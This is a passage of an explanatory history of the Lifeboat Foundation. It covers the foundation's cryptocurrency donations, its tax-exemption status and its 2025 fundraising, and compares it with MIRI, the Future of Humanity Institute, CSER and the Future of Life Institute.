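The foundation adapted and gave away a program that searches for "vanity" bitcoin addresses, which begin with a chosen word. The program generates huge numbers of keys until one gives the right letters. The foundation said that its Windows version ran nearly four times as fast as the old one on high-end AMD graphics cards. The foundation's own donation addresses began with "1Lifeboat" and "1Endowment".

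The endowment also combined recruiting with fundraising. The peercoin enthusiast had first heard of the foundation through an invitation to join its bitcoin board, and was "a little skeptical and surprised" but gave 0.2 bitcoins. The foundation agreed to accept peercoins as soon as this donor suggested it. It later accepted a long list of minor currencies, many of whose websites have since disappeared.

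### What happened to the coins

Anyone can look up the payments into and out of a bitcoin address, though the record does not show who controls the address. Protos' *Lifeboat Foundation's donations are a blast from crypto past* reports that addresses the foundation had once published received a total of over 1,100 bitcoins and about 190 ether, the currency of the Ethereum network.

This count may be too high. Protos observed that coins often moved on to other Lifeboat addresses. If a donor sends 100 coins to one address and the foundation then moves them to another, the two addresses have received 200 coins in total, but the foundation has gained only 100. Change can also inflate the count, because when someone spends part of a bitcoin payment, the remainder comes back as a new payment, sometimes to the same address. Protos did not explain whether it had removed such transfers. But the count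 could also be right, since the fund would have received about 1,100 coins if Cartmell had given 500, other donors had matched them, and a further 100 had come in.

Protos has also given different accounts of what is left. It reported in *Lifeboat Foundation can’t explain where its crypto donations go* that the wallets the foundation currently lists have "nearly nothing in them", and that nobody knows what became of the millions of dollars' worth of bitcoin. In the other, later article, Protos wrote that the foundation still had significant holdings. Both could be true if the foundation moved its coins to addresses it no longer publishes, but Protos gave no figure for the holdings, so they can't be checked.

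An empty wallet can have ordinary explanations. Some of the foundation's coins went to addresses labelled with the names of exchanges, where people both store and sell coins. The foundation spent about $50,000 a year and might well have sold its bitcoins early to pay its bills. Protos contacted the foundation to verify its tax status but had received no reply when it published.

The proceeds of any sale would have depended heavily on its timing. Bitcoin cost about $1,000 at the start of 2017, nearly $20,000 at its peak that December, and around $90,000 in late 2025. The foundation had told other charities that bitcoin's fluctuations were "a minor problem" beside the losses of government currencies, and this proved to be good advice for those who kept their coins. If the foundation kept even a tenth of the 1,100 coins, they would have been worth nearly $10 million at the end of 2025. Its tax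 returns could have shown whether it did, since charities with substantial assets must report those assets, but Protos dates the last return to 2016, just before the price rose sharply.

### Losing and regaining tax exemption

The foundation also lost its 501(c)(3) status, the federal exemption that normally lets donors deduct their gifts, because of the missing returns. An organisation that fails to file for three years in a row loses its exemption automatically. Protos reported that the foundation had been on the tax authority's list of such organisations since 2020. That date fits if the foundation's last return covered 2016, because the third missing return, for 2019, would have been due in 2020.

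Automatic revocation is a penalty for not filing and does not imply fraud. But it matters to donors, and Protos found that the foundation's donation page still called gifts "tax-deductible to the fullest extent of the law".

The foundation seems to have regained its exemption since then. Gudsy, an online directory of nonprofits, lists it as a 501(c)(3) organisation that can receive tax-deductible gifts, with a ruling date of August 2024. The taxpayer number in the listing matches the one on the foundation's old returns, so both refer to the same organisation.

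Both Protos articles describe the exemption as still revoked. Protos corrected the earlier one on February 1, but the year is uncertain, so the articles may have been accurate when published or may have missed the new ruling. An organisation on the revocation list may be exempt again, because the tax authority keeps organisations on the list after reinstating them and adds the date of reinstatement. People who donated between the revocation and August 2024 may not have been entitled to a tax deduction, unless the authority backdated the new exemption, as it sometimes does.

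In January 2026 the Lifeboat Foundation was advertising on its front page for an "HQ Supervisor" near Austin. The duties included financial paperwork and keeping the headquarters clean, and the main requirements were "follow through" and a strong interest in safeguarding humanity.

### The 2025 appeal and after

In December 2025 the foundation launched what it called its first fundraiser in six years. Its goal was $25,000, less than a third of the price of one bitcoin at the time. Such a small goal is easier to understand if the foundation no longer had most of its bitcoin, though a charity can also reasonably ask for donations to avoid spending its endowment.

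The summary of activities that accompanied the appeal had 14 numbered items, and none described progress on a shield or a preserver. Besides the publications and events, the foundation reported its first big website upgrade since 2009, with hundreds of AI-generated images and videos. It congratulated Teachers in Space on receiving a million dollars from Jeff Bezos, who had won the foundation's Guardian Award. It also offered visitors tours in Austin and the use of a guest room.

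The website had become a source of income. Protos found that most recent donors seemed to be businesses, such as divorce lawyers, casinos and cannabis dispensaries, that wanted a link from the site, presumably to improve their search rankings. Gifts from prominent people such as Ray Kurzweil had become rare. Facebook had also started paying the foundation for activity on its Facebook page, which had passed 11,000 followers. This kind of income depends on traffic and visibility, so it rewards frequent posting, whether or not the posts concern existential risk.

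It is unclear how much the appeal raised, but the foundation remained active in the following months. Its *Lifeboat News* (2026) feed carried 15 items in the two days up to the evening of May 1, 2026. Two announced new board members, a lawyer in Dallas and the outgoing president of a space academy in Hong Kong. Two advertised events, including a zero-gravity flight with three astronauts. The other eleven pointed readers to books, articles and papers by members. A few of these dealt directly with the foundation's subject, including Roman Yampolskiy's book about AI that people can neither explain nor control.

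## Why other organisations came to define the field

In February 2014 Lifeboat still appeared alongside the organisations that came to lead the field. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker funded by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, was looking for causes to support. Its *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2014) named seven groups that worked on such risks in general, including Lifeboat, MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge. All seven were small, but the largest two, FHI and MIRI, each had about $1.1 million a year, some twenty times Lifeboat's revenue in 2011.

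Open Philanthropy's listing of Lifeboat was not an endorsement, as it called its inquiry "rather cursory" and said it had little understanding of the groups' track records. But it had mainly talked to two people, one from the Future of Humanity Institute and one from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, so the list suggests that insiders still counted Lifeboat as part of the field.

### Five organisations compared

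The Future of Life Institute (FLI) was founded later in 2014, too late to be on the list. Of the five organisations compared here, only MIRI, which began as the Singularity Institute in 2000, is older than Lifeboat.

| Organisation | Founded | Host | Main funders | Paid researchers | Influential output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifeboat | 2002 | none | small donors | none known | none comparable |
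| MIRI | 2000 | none | Peter Thiel, Jaan Tallinn and others | from its early years | the idea of Friendly AI |
| FHI | 2005 | Oxford | James Martin, later Open Philanthropy | three early hires | *Superintelligence* (2014) |
| CSER | 2012 | Cambridge | Tallinn, research grants | one employee in 2013 | *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), with FHI and others |
| FLI | 2014 | none | Elon Musk, Vitalik Buterin | mostly funds researchers elsewhere | the first academic grants for AI safety |

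FHI owed its start to James Martin, an IT entrepreneur and futurist. According to Ough's *The Misfit Prodigy* (2025), Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million in 2005, then the largest gift in its history. Only a small part went to FHI, enough to pay a few people for three years. Nick Bostrom, the director, used the money to hire researchers with no teaching duties, who could work on questions that had no established method.

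Anders Sandberg, who had discussed Lifeboat's ark on the Extropians list in 2002, was one of the first researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). Eric Drexler, whose warning about grey goo inspired NanoShield, joined later. FHI thus drew on the same circles as Lifeboat, but it paid people to think about these problems full-time.

In its first years FHI worked mainly on the ethics of human enhancement. In 2008 Bostrom co-edited *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a collection on dangers from asteroids to totalitarianism, and then began his own book on the subject. Its chapter on AI grew into *Superintelligence*, in which he argued that creating machines far more intelligent than people might be humanity's last act, for good or ill. Elon Musk and Bill Gates praised the book, and in October 2015 Bostrom briefed a United Nations committee.

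FHI also influenced how companies build AI. Jan Leike and Paul Christiano, who had both spent time there, helped create reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Ough writes that every major language model now depends on this method. Lifeboat had been pursuing the same subject as FHI for three years when FHI opened, so his claim that FHI was then "the world's only institute of its kind" is fair only if he means a university institute.

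The Singularity Institute had no university backing, but it had more money than Lifeboat and focused on a single subject. It raised over $500,000 in 2007, according to a post in the Lifeboat Foundation's *Safeguarding Humanity* blog archive. Lifeboat took almost ten years to raise a similar amount. The institute employed Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had no degree and worked outside academia. He later wrote a chapter on the ethics of AI with Bostrom. Ough regards the chapter as the moment Yudkowsky's ideas entered universities.

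The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has worked mainly by giving money to others. According to its *Finances* page, Musk provided the seed funding for the world's first academic grant program in AI safety. His gift, announced in January 2015, was $10 million. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of Ethereum, donated cryptocurrency valued in press reports at about $665 million. The donation came without conditions, and FLI keeps part of it as an endowment.

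### The people they shared

Several people who built these organisations had first been involved with Lifeboat. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, is the clearest case. When Lifeboat gave him its Guardian Award in 2012, it said he had been an advisory board member and one of its ten largest donors since 2007. He became a top-ten donor to the Singularity Institute in 2010. By 2012 he was setting up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) with the philosopher Huw Price and the astronomer Martin Rees, who had won the Guardian Award in 2004. CSER's *Jaan Tallinn* page also lists him as a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute (FLI).

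Tallinn therefore knew Lifeboat well, and had supported it for five years, when he decided that Cambridge needed a new centre. His reasons for not building up Lifeboat instead are unknown, but the Cambridge project's description, repeated in the award announcement, suggests a possible one. The founders believed that the risks needed "a great deal more scientific investigation", and wanted to direct some of Cambridge's intellectual resources and reputation towards them. Lifeboat had hundreds of scientists on its boards by then, but it did not employ them to investigate anything. Tallinn's undated listing on Lifeboat's website mentions Skype, Kazaa, an early computer game and a thesis on interstellar travel, but no work on existential risk.

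Buterin is a more painful example for Lifeboat. He was on its New Money Systems Board by October 2013, while the foundation was asking supporters for bitcoin. Eight years later, he made FLI rich with a gift of cryptocurrency.

Michael Vassar and Michael Anissimov, both Lifeboat officers in 2006, later worked for the Singularity Institute. Vassar was its president until January 2012, according to Edge's *Michael Vassar*. His listing on the Lifeboat Foundation's website already said that he was worried about unfriendly AI and supported the institute's Friendly AI proposal, but doubted that the proposal was realistic.

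Anissimov became the institute's media director. He also co-organised its Singularity Summit from 2009 to 2012, according to *Michael Anissimov*, by Anissimov, Grognor and PeerInfinity. His work for the two organisations overlapped. World Transformed credits him with helping to devise the Summit in 2005, and he was still explaining Lifeboat's work in *Existential risks, AI, genetic engineering and space exploration* (2007), an interview for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. People in this small community often helped several groups at once. Lifeboat had contact with capable people, but they did their most influential work elsewhere.

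### What the field thought of Lifeboat

FHI staff co-founded the blog Overcoming Bias in 2006, and the forum LessWrong grew out of it. The forum became a meeting place for people who wanted to reduce existential risk, including many who were deciding where to give money. Before the Singularity Institute changed its name in 2013, a careers network for such donors named the institute, FHI and Lifeboat as examples of organisations to support. A forum user objected that Lifeboat kept appearing on lists like this although it didn't seem to do anything useful. Someone from the network agreed and promised to change the network's front page.

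Another user replied that Lifeboat seemed to be raising the prestige of the cause. The critic doubted this because some of the foundation's projects looked ridiculous. The critic thought that joining a board required nothing of the member or the foundation, while each famous name attracted donations and more names.

An early 2008 post on the Lifeboat Foundation's blog provides some evidence for the prestige argument. In it, a new board member described trying to interest an acquaintance in the foundation. The acquaintance was put off by the long beard of Aubrey de Grey, a researcher on ageing whose biography was on the site. The member eventually resorted to listing prominent people on the boards, with their credentials, and admitted that this was an appeal to authority. Such a list could persuade a sceptical outsider to listen, but it was less useful to LessWrong users, who already took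 the subject seriously and wanted to know what their money would achieve.

In March 2011, the AI researcher Richard Loosemore attacked the foundation more harshly. According to one reader's summary, he accused Klien of using it to promote neoconservative politics. The evidence included the "Trojan Horse" passage in Klien's 2007 essay. Loosemore also called the foundation "spectacularly ineffectual". He said that a few people occasionally argued on its discussion list, that nothing happened on its boards as far as he could see, and that all it had ever done was raise money and give Klien a high profile.

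LessWrong users disagreed about the political charge. One distrusted the article because it relied on the Southern Poverty Law Center, a monitor of hate groups that this user considered ideological. Another complained that the link to the article confused Klien with the foundation. A third found no real anti-science agenda in what Klien had written. Users disputed the charge of ineffectiveness much less. One who was not worried about secret motives asked how well Lifeboat reduced existential risk, and nobody answered with an example.

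Some members had similar doubts. In 2015 Harry J. Bentham, who sat on the futurist board, wrote on Beliefnet that the foundation "hasn't actually produced any useful research", though he had made useful contacts through it. His main complaint was that Pamela Geller was also a member. Bentham considered her writing about Islam defamatory and wanted Klien to remove her, but was not yet ready to resign.

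Lifeboat is also missing from at least one history of the field, Beard and Bronson's *A Brief History of Existential Risk* (2023). The chapter traces the subject from early science fiction through nuclear weapons and climate change to the new research institutes, of which it names FHI, FLI, CSER and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute. The omission proves little, because the chapter also leaves out MIRI, which plainly influenced the field. It is mostly about scientists and public campaigns, and gives the institutes only a few lines.

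### Possible explanations

The main reason is that Lifeboat had no paid researchers and relied on volunteers with other jobs. FHI's first grant paid for only a few people, and CSER had a single employee in 2013, but those people had time to write books and papers, train others and follow a problem for years. Like Lifeboat, the early Singularity Institute was poor and unconventional, but it paid Yudkowsky to work on one problem.

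A shortage of money is only part of the reason. Lifeboat took in about $50,000 a year, enough for perhaps one junior researcher if it had spent money on little else. In 2011 more than half of its revenue went to Klien, and in 2013 it chose to save its bitcoins. The 2008 blog post recommended starting with a goal, working out what it requires and then getting that, rather than collecting things that might be useful and then looking for a project to use them in. Lifeboat's recruiting looks much more like the second approach. The lack of research may also have contributed to the shortage of money, since donors prefer organisations that already have research to show.

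Being based at a university helped FHI and CSER, but it cannot have been essential, because neither the Singularity Institute nor FLI was based at one. Oxford brought Bostrom into contact with Martin and made a strange subject more respectable. CSER's founders openly wanted to draw on Cambridge's reputation. But belonging to a university later caused problems for FHI.

Lifeboat's attempt to cover every risk is a better explanation, though breadth alone did not hold back the other organisations. FHI researchers studied topics from pandemics to interstellar war. *The Era of Global Risk*, the 2023 book that Martin Rees co-edited and that contains Beard and Bronson's chapter, covers volcanoes, ecological collapse, biotechnology and military AI. But these institutes had researchers for at least some of their topics. Sandberg, in a passage quoted by Ough, described FHI's method as finding a neglected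 topic, showing that progress was possible, attracting good people and then moving on. Lifeboat had 26 programs by 2011 but employed nobody to work on them.

The choice of subject also mattered. Lifeboat began with nanotechnology, and on AI it mostly endorsed the Singularity Institute's proposal. The institute was already working on AI in 2002, and FHI shifted towards AI in the early 2010s, as machine learning began to advance quickly. This was partly luck, since NanoShield might now be an important early document if nanotechnology had developed as fast as AI did.

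Damage to Lifeboat's reputation explains the least, because most of it came after other organisations were established. When Loosemore's article appeared in 2011, FHI was six years old and the Singularity Institute had long been raising far more money than Lifeboat. Tallinn was still on good enough terms with Lifeboat to be its award winner in 2012.

The Singularity Institute also had an image problem. The LessWrong post *Existential Risk and Public Relations* (2010) criticised it for damaging its own cause. The post argued that people who distrust a speaker become less willing to think about the subject at all, so a speaker with low credibility can make existential risk worse even when the claims are true. The post's author later said that the criticisms of the institute no longer applied. An organisation could evidently recover from a bad reputation if it had work to point to.

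### FHI's closure and the other three

FHI's trouble with Oxford began well before the institute closed. In late 2020 the university stopped it from hiring and also restricted its fundraising. Ough reports that FHI staff blamed the Faculty of Philosophy, which was slow to approve grants and appointments. They joked about a unit of work called "the Oxford", equal to the 308 emails they had read and written to get one small grant into their account. During the pandemic, the researcher Jan Kulveit was offered money to extend a successful COVID-19 forecasting project worldwide, but accepting it through the university proved too difficult.

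FHI was partly at fault. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former senior staff member, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran its programme for young researchers, resigned in August 2021 with a letter that praised Bostrom's ideas but criticised him for delegating badly and neglecting relations with the university.

In January 2023 Bostrom published and apologised for a 1996 email in which he had written that black people were less intelligent than white people. The university suspended him during an investigation, then told him in August that it did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere. It closed FHI on April 16, 2024. According to Bostrom, Oxford said that it lacked the capacity to manage the institute and that the email had played no part in the decision. Ough's account relies largely on former FHI staff, because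 the university gave him only a general statement and the faculty's chairman declined to comment.

Much of the work continued elsewhere. The Centre for the Governance of AI, which began inside FHI, is now independent. Sandberg joined a research institute in Stockholm, and the philosopher Toby Ord went to Forethought, a nonprofit that studies the transition to superintelligent AI. Bostrom founded the Macrostrategy Research Initiative in 2024, according to his CV.

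MIRI changed course in the same year, announcing in January 2024 that it would put policy and public communication ahead of technical research because it no longer expected the research to succeed in time. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which calls for an international halt to the development of superintelligence. MIRI now mainly tries to persuade the public, which was always a large part of Lifeboat's activity, but MIRI came to this after two decades of work on a single problem and has a specific demand.

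CSER has kept a broader focus, and its researchers study natural disasters and the collapse of societies as well as AI. It became part of Cambridge's new Institute for Technology and Humanity in 2023.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has become by far the richest of the group. It spent $46.2 million in 2025, including $26.7 million on grants to other charities and $5.8 million on media and outreach. Lifeboat hoped to raise $25,000 in its December 2025 appeal, about as much as FLI spent every five hours that year. FLI also campaigns, most famously with its March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. It refuses money from companies trying to build artificial general intelligence, including Musk's, although Musk paid for its first grants.

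FLI's endowment shows that Lifeboat's idea of living off donated cryptocurrency was workable. In 2025 FLI raised little new money and covered the shortfall from its reserves. It also publishes audited accounts, whereas nobody outside Lifeboat can say what happened to its bitcoins.

Lifeboat has outlasted FHI, which existed for 19 years. No university faculty could freeze Lifeboat's hiring, it had no large payroll, and its founder was willing to keep running it for little money. This independence is an advantage, but MIRI and FLI have it too, and they pay staff. Survival is also a poor measure of influence. When FHI closed, its researchers took their projects to other institutions, and companies kept using methods its alumni had helped invent. If Lifeboat closed, it would have no research team to continue its work elsewhere, and its advisers would keep the jobs they already have.
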